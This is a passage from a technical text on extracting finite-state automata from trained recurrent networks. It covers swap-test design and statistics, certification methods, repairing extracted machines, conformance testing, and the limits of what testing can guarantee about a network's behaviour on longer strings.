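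Researchers should hold out whole sequences for testing, because neighbouring positions in one sequence share most of their history. They should also keep training and test data separate when choosing donors, the examples that supply replacement activations. *Where Grokking Happens* (2026) arranged its examples in a single cycle, so each was a donor exactly once and none was its own donor. Training examples never supplied activations to test examples.

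Random strings visit some states too rarely. In the language without 000, 79% of random strings of length 20 end in the state "dead" and only 3% in "two". About three of 100 random donors would therefore represent "two", although that state has the most important transition, the one on 0 to "dead". A better design uses the same number of swaps for each ordered pair of states. Four states give 12 ordered pairs, so 240 different-state swaps allow 20 for each. Rare transitions also need extra sampling, for example through added suffixes that begin with the rare symbol. To get an average for ordinary strings as well, the researcher can weight each pair's score by how often the pair occurs in them.

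Scores should also be reported separately for each range of suffix lengths, because an average over all lengths hides differences between machines. The late positions of a long suffix are the easiest to pass in a machine that quickly loses information about its earlier states, but the hardest in a permutation automaton. As with any swap, the score should include only pairs whose predicted continuations differ.

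### Networks or swaps as the unit

If the claim is about one trained network, each independently drawn swap is a data point. But when the claim is about a training method, such as "GRUs trained on parity learn the two-state machine", each trained network counts as one data point, because even a thousand swaps in one network provide very little evidence about another.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how different networks with the same behavior can be. The researchers trained 30 gated recurrent networks with six hidden units on running parity, and all 30 were 100% accurate. They then copied units from a donor run into a recipient run and looked for the smallest set that made the output follow the donor more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. Half of the donor-recipient pairs already had the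 same parity, so success on the other half may have been as low as 80%. Someone who studied only one network could easily have reported a "parity circuit" that most of the others do not have.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) uses the term "pseudoreplication" for the mistake of counting related observations as independent. Suppose a researcher runs 1,000 swaps in each of five networks. Four networks pass every swap and the fifth passes half, for an average of 90%. Treating all 5,000 swaps as independent gives a margin of error of less than one percentage point, but treating each network as one data point gives a margin of about 28 points. The larger margin is crude, since no pass rate can exceed 100%, but it gives a much better idea of how little five networks establish. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) avoids this mistake by reducing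 all the interventions on a network to one score before comparing networks.

Allowing for variation between training runs can change a study's conclusion. In *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026), a study of models trained on records of people's daily lives, the 95% interval for one effect was 0.0004 to 0.0075 when the calculation averaged over training runs. When it also allowed for variation between runs, the interval widened to −0.0031 to 0.0128, which includes zero, and the study reported no effect.

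*Markovian Circuit Tracing* uses only five networks. By chance alone, all five would show an effect in the predicted direction one time in 32. A test that uses only the direction of the effect therefore can't give a p-value below 0.031, however many swaps each network undergoes. For this reason, the paper puts more weight on the size of the effects and their consistency across networks than on p-values.

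### When no swap fails

A perfect record does not mean that the failure rate is zero. Suppose each swap fails with probability $\pi$, independently of the others. The chance that $n$ swaps all pass is $(1-\pi)^n$. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, set this equal to $\alpha$, the accepted risk of error, and solve for the largest failure rate still compatible with the data:

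$$\pi_{\max} = 1 - \alpha^{1/n}.$$

At 95% confidence ($\alpha = 0.05$), the upper bound on the failure rate after $n$ tests with no failures is close to $3/n$. Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30.

Zhou and colleagues' looped transformers passed all 237 eligible swaps. For $n = 237$, the exact upper bound on the failure rate is 1.26%, and the rule of three gives 1.27%. The result is therefore compatible with a failure rate as high as about one swap in 80 for any one of those models. Lowering the bound below 1% requires 299 swaps without a failure, and lowering it below 0.1% requires 2,995. In the balanced design with 20 swaps for each pair of states, a test with no failures bounds the failure rate at 1.2% overall, but only at 14% for any single pair.

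The ten models that passed were tested on the same 237 swaps, so the results are not 2,370 independent trials. If the models are independent runs of one training method, they provide ten data points about that method. Zero failures in ten trials is consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to 26% of networks trained the same way failing at least one of these swaps.

Swaps within one network can also depend on each other. Suppose a researcher takes 30 random prefixes and tests every pair once, 435 swaps in total. If all of them pass, the formula gives a bound of 0.7%. But each prefix takes part in 29 swaps, and one unusual hidden vector could affect all 29. The 435 pairs can be split into 29 groups of 15, with no prefix appearing twice in the same group. Only the swaps within one group are independent, and 15 passes give a bound of 18%.

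An inequality due to Janson makes the same correction when some swaps fail. *On the number of generalized Sidon sets* (2018) uses a form in which $n$ trials count as $n/(d+1)$ independent trials if each depends on at most $d$ others. *Hölder-type inequalities and their applications to concentration and correlation bounds* (2015) states a sharper version, which here divides $n$ by the number of rounds, giving 435/29 = 15. If each of the 237 swaps shared a prefix with up to nine others, at least 24 of them would still share no prefix with each other, and the bound would rise from 1.3% to about 12%. In complete RNN swaps, the recipient has no influence, so adding new recipients does not increase $n$.

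Sampling is unnecessary when strings are very short. For example, He and colleagues used prefixes and suffixes of three symbols, which gives only 512 combinations, and computed the success rate over all of them.

### Certified Interventional Fidelity

The zero-failure bound assumes that the researcher fixed $n$ in advance and drew the swaps at random. In practice, researchers check results as they come in, stop when the results look good, or look for swaps that fail. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives a method that remains valid in all these cases. It was developed for feed-forward networks and transformers, but it requires only a score for each intervention, so it suits swaps in RNNs just as well.

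The researcher first declares a distribution of inputs, a distribution of interventions and a score between 0 and 1. In a swap test, the score could be 1 if every output in the continuation matches the machine's prediction and 0 otherwise. The method certifies a statement about the average score over both distributions, such as that it is at least 95%. The certificate applies to one network and one kind of intervention, and it does not establish that the score measures the right thing.

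An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% risk of being wrong at one chosen sample size, and a researcher who checks after every swap takes that risk again and again. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that are all correct together with 95% probability. The simplest construction divides the allowed error $\delta$ among the sample sizes:

$$\delta_n = \frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}, \qquad \text{margin}_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}.$$

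Here $\pi$ is the constant 3.14…, and the $\delta_n$ sum to $\delta$. After 5,000 trials the margin is 4.6 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for an interval that is valid only if the results are checked once.

A method based on betting is much more efficient. For each possible value $m$ of the true average, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against $m$ on every trial. If $m$ is the true value, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The method therefore rules out every $m$ for which the gambler reaches 20 units. When nearly all scores are the same, it rules out wrong values quickly.

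Asiaee tested both constructions by comparing a network that recognises handwritten digits with simplified versions of it. One version kept 256 of the 512 units in a layer and matched the original after about 99% of interventions that swapped each unit with probability 0.1. To certify a match rate of at least 95%, the betting construction needed 252 trials and the simpler one needed 6,888. When each unit was swapped with probability 0.5, the same version matched only 69% of the time, and no simplified version could be certified even at 90%. A certificate therefore means little without a description of the interventions it covers.

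With no failures, betting needed 64 trials to certify 90% and 125 to certify 95%. The zero-failure bound needs 29 and 59, so the option to check continuously roughly doubles the number of trials required.

The method also lets the researcher concentrate on suspicious cases. Suppose one transition accounts for 1% of the declared swaps but seems to fail often. The researcher draws 70% of the swaps from the declared distribution and spends the other 30% on that transition, which then makes up 30.7% of the sample. The researcher corrects for this by giving each of its swaps a weight of 0.01/0.307, or about 0.03, and every other swap a weight of 1/0.7, or about 1.4. The weighted average still estimates the original quantity.

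Sampling that adapts to past failures is useful for collecting more of them, but it is slow to certify success. When a simplified network's true fidelity was about 92%, random sampling needed a median of 1,217 trials to certify 90% fidelity, while adaptive sampling needed 3,800. A researcher can reasonably use random swaps for the headline figure and adaptive swaps to find out what goes wrong.

The gap between the true rate and the target matters even more for the number of swaps needed. For a related kind of certificate, He and colleagues show that the number of trials grows with the inverse square of this gap. Certifying 95% takes roughly four times as many swaps if the true rate is 96% as it does if it is 97%.

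Reporting the best of many candidates requires a further correction. With $K$ candidate machines or sets of units, the simplest correction is to allow each an error of only $\delta/K$. He et al. measured the effect of omitting a correction when searching language models for small sets of components that carry the answer. They set the target half a percentage point above what the best set could achieve, so the claim that some set reached it was false. The best score on a batch of 100 prompts supported the false claim 38% of the time, and the best score on a batch of 2,000 still did so 16% of the time. Their certificates never supported the claim in 3,600 attempts.

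## Diagnosing a failed test and repairing the machine

A failed test shows that something in the explanation is wrong, but the fault may lie in the machine, the state map, the inserted vector or the network's own behaviour. The pattern of passes and failures usually narrows down the possibilities. The table assumes that the copy-back control passes, so the replacement code is not the cause.

| Pattern of results | Likely cause | What to try next |
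|---|---|---|
| Same-state swaps pass on short suffixes but fail on longer ones | The extraction merged two states | Split the state, using the failing suffix |
| Swaps with real vectors pass, but the state's mean fails | The mean is a bad representative | Use a real vector, or one mean per cluster |
| Complete swaps pass, but partial swaps fail | The chosen directions do not carry the whole state | Learn the directions again, or copy more of them |
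| Disagreement grows with string length | The hidden vector drifts, or no small machine captures the behaviour | Extract again with more clusters |
| The machine has more states than its outputs need | Duplicate states, or a finer computation inside the network | Minimise, then look at when the network visits the extra states |

The last two rows each have two possible causes. The researcher can distinguish drift from behaviour that no small machine captures by repeating the extraction with, say, 20, 40 and 80 clusters and minimising each result. If the minimised machine stays the same size and the remaining errors come late in long strings, drift is the likely cause. If the minimised machine grows every time, the network probably distinguishes more histories than a small machine can.

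Extra states that the network visits only in the first few steps are probably duplicates left over from short histories. If the network keeps cycling through the extra states in a regular order, it may be tracking something finer than the task requires, such as the number of 1s modulo 6 when the output depends only on parity. Complete swaps cannot distinguish these two cases, because the minimised machine and the larger one predict the same outputs.

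### Splitting a state with the failing suffix

Suppose a network perfectly recognises the language of strings without 0000, but the extraction put histories that end in one, two or three 0s into a single state, "some". On another 0, about six in seven of its vectors stay in "some", so a machine that keeps the most frequent transition accepts every string. A same-state swap with donor 000 and recipient 0 exposes the error on the suffix 0, since the network rejects 0000 and accepts 00. The repair has five steps:

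1. Cut the suffix off at the first output where the two runs differ.
2. Start the network from every stored vector of the faulty state, let it read the suffix, and sort the vectors by the output. Here the suffix 0 separates the vectors for three 0s from those for one or two.
3. Fit a classifier to the two groups and add it to the state map.
4. Count the transitions again, and split any state whose transitions now conflict. In the example, the state for one or two 0s leads partly to itself and partly to the new state for three. The suffix 00 separates the two cases.
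5. Minimise the machine, freeze it together with the map, and test both on fresh sequences.

Step 4 matters as much as the first split. If the researcher stopped after step 3 and kept the most frequent transitions, the machine would still accept every string, because it would never reach the state for three 0s.

The second step groups vectors by what the network does next, regardless of how close together they lie, so a classifier may fail to separate the groups on held-out vectors. In that case the machine still needs the extra state, but the researcher has no simple map from vectors to that state. The next thing to try is a more flexible classifier or more data.

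Jacobsson, Frank and Federici's *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing* describes CrySSMEx, a program that automates a similar loop. CrySSMEx starts with a single state. In each round, it splits states whose vectors lead to different outputs. Where the outputs agree but the next states differ, it splits by next state, using the input symbol with the least predictable destination. It then merges states that it cannot distinguish using the recorded data, and it stops when every transition is deterministic.

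They ran it on a network with 1,000 recurrent units that predicts the next word in sentences such as "boys that see girl like woman". The first round gave five states, one for each kind of predicted word. This machine sometimes predicted the end of the sentence after "boys that see woman", a mistake the network does not make. It had only one state for predicting a noun, so it treated "woman" as the fourth word the same as "woman" as the sixth, where the sentence may end. The second round split both the noun state and the state for predicting "that", for a total of seven states.

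Merging can go wrong when the data contain no continuation from some state, because nothing then distinguishes that state from any other. Jacobsson and colleagues point out that their merging rule could then collapse the whole machine back into one state. A cautious rule merges two states only if the data contain a transition on every symbol from both.

A loop of this kind can also pass the test trivially, because in the extreme case it gives every vector its own state. The number of states after each round and the score on fresh strings show whether the repair is improving the machine.

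### When the network is at fault

Sometimes every repair makes the machine bigger because the network's behaviour is complicated. L\* adds a state only when the network's outputs require one, so a large L\* machine reflects that behaviour. Clustering, however, can produce a large machine simply because the clusters were poorly chosen.

In one example from the extended version of their study (2024), Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU on correctly nested brackets of three kinds, mixed with the letters a, b and c, which have no effect on the nesting. The proposed machines grew slowly at first as L\* learned deeper nestings, and the 24th had 26 states. After one more counterexample, [([])], the next machine had 47. One of the new states accepts [([a]]), where the brackets close in the wrong order, and the GRU accepts that string too. The GRU apparently first went wrong at the letter a, which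 should have changed nothing.

When an extracted machine misclassifies a string, running the string through the unmodified network shows whether the error comes from the network or the extraction. If the network classifies the string the same way, it has not learned the intended language; otherwise, the machine needs repair. For example, a second extraction from the same GRU searched for counterexamples only among short strings sampled from the network's own predictions. Its final machine accepted ]]]}, but the GRU does not.

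Allowing more time for extraction does not always repair the machine. For some target automata with ten states and ten symbols, Weiss and colleagues' networks scored below 80% on their own test sets. Raising the extraction time limit from 50 to 1,000 seconds only slightly improved the machines' agreement with these networks. L\* used most of the extra time to enlarge machines that were already big.

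The 2023 TAYSIR competition provides a broader set of cases. Its organizers gave participants 11 trained classifiers (ten recurrent networks and one transformer) and asked for simpler models that imitate them (Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues, 2023, *TAYSIR Competition*). *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers* (Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig, 2023) describes the winning entry, which used L\* and a related algorithm. *Results of Neural-Checker Toolbox in Taysir 2023 Competition* (Mayr, Yovine and colleagues, 2023) describes another entry that used L\*.

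For networks 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7, both teams found machines with between 2 and 10 states. The other six were harder:

| Network | Training data | Network's accuracy | States, Muškardin and colleagues | States, Mayr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Regular language | 99.8% | 7,708 | 38,400 |
| 6 | Regular language | 99.7% | 18 | 2 |
| 8 | Proteins (enzyme or not) | 73.0% | no useful machine | 1 |
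| 9 | Context-free language | 63.9% | about 200, stopped early | 33,700 |
| 10 | Context-free language | 64.7% | about 1,500, stopped early | 18,300 |
| 11 | Proteins (enzyme or not) | 59.8% | about 500, stopped early | 16,000 |

For network 6, the most instructive case, two machines of very different sizes both made almost no errors on the competition's test set. But when Muškardin and colleagues searched harder for counterexamples, they found many, and the machine grew well beyond 18 states. They suspect that the network learned a regular language imperfectly, and the organisers' list of training data confirms that the language was regular. A small machine describes this network's usual behaviour well but omits the exceptions.

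Network 1 was trained on a regular language, though Muškardin and colleagues thought it might be following a context-free one. The complexity therefore came from the network. Reading each string in both directions may be part of the reason, because a left-to-right automaton can need up to $2^n$ states to match an $n$-state machine that reads from right to left. It cannot be the whole reason, because networks 2 and 4 also read in both directions and have small machines. The swap test assumes that the suffix comes after the hidden vector, so it does not suit a network whose hidden vectors depend on later symbols.

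On network 8, longer extraction made Mayr and colleagues' machines larger and less accurate. Their best entry was a one-state machine that rejects every string, and it disagreed with the network on about a third of the test strings.

These results do not show how often trained networks are irregular, because Eyraud and colleagues skewed the competition towards difficult cases by leaving out every network that their own simple clustering method could imitate. The two teams' error rates are also hard to compare. On network 1 they are 0.075% and 8.4%, a gap so large that one team may have printed a fraction as a percentage.

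When a test fails because the network itself makes mistakes, the researcher has to decide whether the machine should reproduce them. Adding states for every mistake makes the machine more faithful but soon makes it unreadable, so it is often better to keep the small machine and publish its error rate with a list of the strings where the network departs from it. Presenting the intended language as the network's actual behaviour would hide the mistakes the test found.

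### The right machine depends on the checkpoint

A machine describes the network at one checkpoint, a saved copy from one moment in training. In the parity study, van Rossem and Saxe extracted an automaton after every pass through the training data. At first it had few states and its outputs were random. It then grew into the tree described earlier, which has 2,047 states if it is complete for strings of up to ten symbols. Its states began to merge at about the time the training error reached zero.

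The two-state parity machine would get very different results at these checkpoints. At the tree stage, complete swaps should pass when the donor prefix and suffix total at most ten symbols, and may fail when they are longer. After the merging, the error fell at all tested lengths at the same time, and the network was correct on strings of up to 10,000 symbols. Repairing the earlier machine by adding states would have described a tree that the merging soon removed.

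Van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging by continuity. If two histories require the same outputs and one already produces them, moving the other's hidden vector closer also improves its outputs. In their simplified model, two such histories merge if

$$C < N\,G^{\,n-m}.$$

Here $m$ is the length of the shorter history, $n$ is the length of the shortest continuation in the training data, and $N$ is the number of continuations. At the start of training, each symbol multiplies the distance between vectors by $G$ on average, where $G$ is below 1. $C$ is a constant that depends on the network. With everything else fixed, adding one symbol to the shorter history multiplies the right-hand side by $1/G$. This is why short histories are a source of the duplicate states in the diagnostic table.

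Which machine is right also depends on the amount of data and the size of the initial weights. Across many training runs, accuracy on strings of length 100 jumped from 50% to 100% once there was enough data and the initial weights were small enough. The networks at 100% had learned a finite machine, while those at 50% had memorised a tree. Training accuracy could not be used to distinguish them, because all the networks fitted the training set.

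The number of states also depends on a distance threshold, because the extraction treats vectors as one state if they are close enough. If all the vectors had moved closer together, states would have seemed to merge. Van Rossem and Saxe checked for this and found that the average distance between vectors never fell during training. They saw similar merging in networks with tanh units and on randomly generated automata with up to seven states.

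### Continuous dynamics

Repair by splitting clusters works only if the splitting eventually stops. In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen gives an example where it never does. The network has three tanh units, receives no input, and outputs A or B depending on the sign of one unit. Kolen started it from 1,000 points within a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh update, the points lay on both sides of the boundary between A and B. By the fiftieth, they had spread over the whole region the network visits, so every cluster, however small, would need splitting again.

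A simpler system, which Kolen also mentions, shows how much a finite machine can still do. It doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part:

$$x_{t+1} = 2x_t \bmod 1.$$

Suppose the output is 1 when $x_t$ is at least one half and 0 otherwise, so the outputs are the binary digits of the starting number. If we divide the range into $2^k$ equal intervals and treat each as a state, the state determines the next $k$ outputs but none after them. Predicting 20 outputs takes about a million states, and each further output doubles that number. If differences within a state shrink instead, a fixed number of states can be enough for strings of any length.

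A researcher can measure which case applies by taking pairs of hidden vectors from the same state, running the network on the same suffix from both, and recording the distance between them after each symbol. If the distance shrinks, further splitting is likely to finish. If it grows steadily, each split extends the predictions by only a few symbols.

Kolen's three-unit network is a constructed example, so it does not show how often training produces such behaviour. Extraction succeeds on small regular languages, which suggests that the behaviour is uncommon there. Wiles, Blair and Bodén note in *Representation Beyond Finite States* that recurrent networks can represent an automaton's states as regions of the hidden space, but can also learn languages that no finite automaton can recognise.

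Kolen accepts extraction without reservation in one case, when an engineer wants a state machine and will discard the network afterwards. The engineer then need not care about the network's dynamics. Someone who offers the machine as an explanation of the network cannot use this defence.

More recent evidence comes from Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*. They fed random noise into recurrent networks and trained them to produce the same output statistics as hidden Markov models with two to five states. Without noise, each network settled at a single resting point instead of having a separate one for each hidden state. The penalty on large weights in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* is meant to encourage such separate resting points.

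With noise, the hidden vector moved around a loop. It stayed in a slow region, drifted to the edge, and crossed quickly to the next region. In the network trained on a two-state model, two groups of three neurons started the crossings. Silencing these neurons trapped the network in its current region, and doubling their activity made it overshoot the next. The network kept switching normally when the researchers manipulated neurons outside the circuit that feeds noise to these six.

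A two-state machine is a reasonable summary of that network because each slow region has its own output probabilities, but it leaves out the timing of switches between regions. A vector near the edge of a region is closer to crossing than one in the middle, so a same-state swap between them would probably change when the next switch happens.

The mismatch is greater for models whose states form a chain. When Torre and colleagues increased the number of states from two to five, the networks formed no additional slow regions and instead produced the intermediate output probabilities by changing the output rule applied to positions on the loop. K-means with five clusters would still return five states, but the researcher would have chosen the borders between them. When the hidden Markov model had three fully connected states or four in a cycle, the networks developed several loops between different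 pairs of slow regions, which a finite description fits better. All these networks receive continuous noise instead of symbols, so they are not direct counterexamples to extraction from networks trained on regular languages.

A finite machine can remain a useful approximation in all these cases if the researcher states its limits. When small differences grow in the network, the researcher can report the longest suffix on which same-state swaps still pass at an acceptable rate. When the network has slow regions, a machine with random transitions can describe how often the network switches, though not exactly when. A machine too large to read can still be a compact substitute for the network. Muškardin and colleagues estimate that an automaton with 1,000 states and ten input symbols takes up only 37 kilobytes.

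## What can be guaranteed beyond the tested sequences

Any finite set of tests has a longest string, and a network could match its extracted machine on all strings up to that length but differ on longer ones. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, give this as the reason no finite set of tests can prove two machines equivalent without a further assumption. The induction from exact single steps covers strings of every length, but it assumes zero error at every vector the network can reach, which a finite sample cannot establish either.

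### When the number of states has a known limit

The W-method, which Chow and Vasilevskii developed independently in the 1970s, comes from conformance testing, where an engineer checks whether a black-box system behaves like a known specification. Here the extracted machine is the specification and the network is the black box. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, describe the method for a DFA. It needs a set $C$ with a string leading to each state, and a set $W$ with a distinguishing suffix for each pair of states. Both sets also contain the empty string. If the network's behaviour may need up to $k$ more states than the machine has, the tests are

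$$T = C\cdot\Sigma^{\le k+1}\cdot W.$$

Each test is a string from $C$, then at most $k+1$ arbitrary symbols, then a suffix from $W$. If the network passes every test, the strings in $C$ must lead to as many different states of the network as the machine has, because the suffixes in $W$ distinguish them. At most $k$ states remain, and $k$ further symbols are enough to reach any of them. One more symbol covers every transition, and the suffix identifies the state it leads to.

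For the language without 000, $C$ consists of the empty string, 0, 00 and 000, and $W$ consists of the empty string, 0 and 00. With $k = 0$ this gives 19 different tests. If the network behaves like a machine with at most four states and agrees with the automaton on those 19 strings, then it agrees on all strings. Allowing for each additional state roughly doubles the number of tests.

| States the network may need | Number of tests | Longest test |
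|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19 | 6 symbols |
| 5 | 39 | 7 symbols |
| 14 | 20,479 | 16 symbols |
| 24 | 20,971,519 | 26 symbols |
| 34 | about 21 billion | 36 symbols |

In general, according to *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022), the number of tests for a machine with $n$ states grows at most like $n^2|\Sigma|^{k+1}$. Testing is therefore feasible for large machines but not for large $k$.

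Researchers seldom know how many states a network's behaviour needs. Even in ordinary software, one extra yes-or-no variable can double the number of states, as Vaandrager and Melse point out. A network that stores its hidden vector in a fixed number of bits has a finite number of states, but the limit can be very large. Under a formula from Papazov and colleagues, 11 hidden numbers of 32 bits each allow up to $2^{352}$ hidden vectors, or about $10^{106}$. The size of the extracted machine doesn't reliably indicate how many states are needed either, because a small machine can pass a large test set and still lack some of them, as with network 6 in the TAYSIR competition.

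Vaandrager and Melse replace the limit on states with a weaker assumption, that every state of the tested system can be reached by a string from $C$ followed by at most $k$ symbols, and prove that the W-method's tests are still sufficient. In the example, the 20,479 tests for $k = 10$ then cover machines with as many as 5,119 states, provided that every state can be reached this way. This is plausible for a network whose odd behaviour starts within a few symbols of an ordinary state, but not for one whose hidden vectors drift and reach the wrong state only after hundreds of symbols, as happened in many of the affine networks that Chung and colleagues tested.

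The tests can be useful even when nobody believes the assumption. In *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues (2022) used conformance testing guided by the learned machine to find counterexamples to machines that other methods had extracted from RNNs.

### Random sampling in L\*

Weiss and colleagues answer L\*'s equivalence queries by searching through the network's hidden vectors for a counterexample. If the search finds none, that does not guarantee that the extracted automaton matches the network. They note that the L\* automaton and the automaton built from regions of the hidden space can agree completely while the network differs from both.

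Random sampling does give a guarantee, as Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, showed. The researcher fixes a probability distribution over strings, draws strings from it, and accepts the machine if it agrees with the network on all of them. If the machine is wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of that distribution, it survives $q$ independent draws with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^q$. L\* may propose many machines, and each has its own chance of slipping through, so the $i$-th proposal may use up only $\delta/2^i$ of the total allowed risk $\delta$. This leads to the sample size

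$$q_i = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i\ln 2\Big),$$

which *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026) adopts for extraction from neural networks.

For 1% error and 95% confidence, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$. The first proposal requires 369 strings, the second 439 and the tenth 993, and ten proposals together require about 6,800. A researcher who fixes the machine beforehand and checks it only once needs 299, by the same formula as for swaps without a failure. These numbers don't depend on the size of the network or the number of states.

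The guarantee requires this little testing because it covers only the chosen distribution. Suppose the sampler stops with probability 0.1 before each symbol. Strings of 44 or more symbols then make up slightly less than 1% of the distribution, so a machine could be wrong on all of them and still meet the 1% error bound. A different sampler would only move this cut-off, because any distribution over finite strings has less than 1% of its weight beyond some length.

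Rare strings cause the same trouble at any length. For the first Tomita language, the one-state machine that rejects everything will almost certainly pass the test on random strings of length 20. Its error will truly be below 1%, but the machine explains nothing. It makes sense to search the hidden vectors for counterexamples first, then estimate the error of the machine that remains by sampling from a distribution in which the strings that matter are common.

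### Exact comparison with an automaton

Marzouk and de la Higuera's undecidability result means that inspecting a network's weights cannot replace sampling in general. The result applies to networks with ReLU units that assign a weight to each string and calculate with exact fractions of unlimited length. This precision lets a hidden vector hold the whole memory of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

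The proof starts from a one-state automaton that gives the string of $n$ a's the weight $1/2^{n+1}$. It then constructs a network that simulates a Turing machine while reading the a's. The network gives the same weights as the automaton while the simulated machine runs, and different weights once it halts. A procedure that could always decide whether the network and the automaton are equivalent could therefore decide whether any given program halts, which is impossible.

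They also consider easier versions of the question:

| Question about a network and an automaton | Answer |
|---|---|
| Do they give every string the same weight? | No algorithm can always decide |
| Do they agree on all strings up to a given length? | Decidable, but EXP-hard |
| If both define probabilities, does any string's probability differ by more than $c$? | Decidable |
| The same question, up to a given length | NP-hard |

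A simple algorithm answers the third question. It lists strings until their probabilities sum to at least $1-c$ in each model. Every remaining string has probability at most $c$ in both models, so the two models' probabilities for it differ by at most $c$.

These results are only partly discouraging for extraction. The first assumes unlimited precision, and Marzouk and de la Higuera leave open whether it also holds for sigmoid or tanh units. With a fixed number of bits, comparison with a DFA is decidable in principle, but there are too many possible hidden vectors for it to be feasible in practice. The NP-hardness result extends to LSTMs, GRUs and fixed precision. But the network in that proof doesn't use its memory, and the difficulty comes from the automaton, which has several transitions for the same symbol. The result therefore has little bearing on the deterministic machines that most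 extraction methods produce. None of the results rules out a proof for one particular network or machine.

### Machines with a proof for every length

Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion give such proofs for machines they extracted from trained networks. The networks act as controllers on an unbounded grid of cells. At each step, a controller reads the symbol in its current cell, writes a symbol there, and moves to another cell or stops. The networks were trained on traces of a hand-written expert program, which record what it read, wrote and did next but not its internal state. Most of the networks update their hidden vector by multiplying it by a matrix that depends on the input symbol, $h_t = A[x_t]\,h_{t-1}$. Two more matrices score the possible writes and moves, and the controller carries out the highest-scoring write and move.

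For binary addition, Papazov and colleagues trained networks on 25 traces with numbers of at most three digits. Several of the networks then added 5,000-digit numbers without a mistake, which takes more than 50 million steps when every digit is a 1. The other tasks were decimal addition, binary and decimal multiplication, and a universal interpreter, which reads a Turing machine's description from the grid and runs the machine.

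The choice of test inputs mattered greatly. Nine networks, each trained on binary addition with a different schedule, all correctly added ten random pairs of 5,000-digit numbers. But four of them failed at that length when each number consisted of one repeated digit, a pattern that random sampling would almost never produce.

To extract a machine, the researchers group hidden vectors by distance:

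1. Run the network on sampled inputs, let its own actions determine what it reads next, and record every hidden vector.
2. Link any two vectors that are closer than a threshold. Vectors connected by a chain of links form one state.
3. Check the recorded transitions. If the same symbol leads to different actions from one state, the threshold is too large.
4. If a symbol leads from one state to several, merge those states and check again.
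5. After a conflict, halve the threshold and return to step 2. Otherwise, minimise the machine.

Transitions that no recorded run used remain undefined.

| Task | Runs recorded | Graph stopped changing at run | States extracted | States in the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 100 | 4 | 22 | 11 |
| Binary multiplication | 100 | 42 | 61 | 32 |
| Decimal addition | 250 | 143 | 52 | 19 |
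| Decimal multiplication | 2,000 | 1,870 | 182 | 108 |
| Universal interpreter | 100 | 23 | 44 | 15 |

The extracted machines are up to three times as large as the experts but behave identically on every valid input. They are larger partly because the minimisation keeps two states separate when only one of them has a transition for some symbol, even if that symbol can never occur in the other state.

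Each proof divides the expert's work into phases, such as looking for the plus sign or passing on a carry, and lists the machine's possible states in each phase. A finite check confirms that, for every symbol that can occur in a phase, the machine and the expert take the same action and move to matching phases. A separate argument about the grid's layout shows that the phases cover every valid input, and induction extends the agreement to runs of any length. Binary addition required 50 checks and decimal multiplication required 1,509. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs, the researchers verified them, and programs checked the finite parts.

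There are eight proofs, five for the machines in the table and three for machines from a second extraction method. They cover sums and products of any length, and the interpreter on every binary Turing machine with a non-empty input. The restriction to non-empty inputs is necessary for the interpreter in the table because all its recorded runs began with five-symbol inputs, so it has no transition for a blank cell at the start.

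### Wrong machines that fit all the short examples

Papazov and colleagues also show that a machine can match the expert on every short example and still fail on longer ones. They built a 14-state machine for binary addition that copies the 11-state expert but counts the digits of the first number and stops at the fourth. It matches the expert step by step on all 196 pairs of numbers with at most three digits. On 1111 + 1, it stops at the fourth step without finishing the sum. A 38-state machine for multiplication does the same at the sixth digit, so it matches the 32-state expert on all 3,844 pairs of numbers with at most five digits.

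Neither training on every possible short example nor testing fidelity on the same examples could have ruled out these machines. A reliable upper bound on the number of states would have helped. If a researcher knew that the addition controller had at most 14 states, the W-method with the 11-state expert as its specification would test every string of four symbols, and 1111 would reveal the fault.

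The trained networks mostly avoided such solutions. The larger networks of the second type had enough capacity for them, but in five of six configurations on each task they still generalised to the maximum test length. Gradient descent seems to favour rules that keep working on longer inputs. Papazov and colleagues do not establish why, so this tendency is a reason for optimism but cannot serve as a premise in a proof.

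### No general way to find a sufficient test length

Testing whether two finite machines agree can stop at the bound of $m+n-2$ symbols. For controllers on an unbounded grid, Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can take any two controllers and return a length $L$ such that agreement on all inputs up to length $L$ implies agreement on all inputs.

The proof again uses the halting problem. For any program, we can build two controllers that simulate it for as many steps as their input has symbols. They act identically, except that their final actions differ if the program has halted by then. They therefore agree on every input exactly when the program never halts. If an algorithm could supply a sufficient length $L$, a researcher could find out whether the program halts by running both controllers on all inputs up to length $L$.

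The controllers are finite machines, so the difficulty comes from the grid. What a controller reads depends on what it wrote earlier, and two controllers may differ only on a sequence of readings that never arises. Deciding whether it arises can require following a computation of unlimited length. The lemma therefore applies to an RNN that acts on unbounded surroundings and reads the results, but not to one that classifies strings it is given. Even when the lemma applies, a researcher can sometimes prove agreement from the structure of a particular controller, as in the eight proofs.

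### From the machine back to the network

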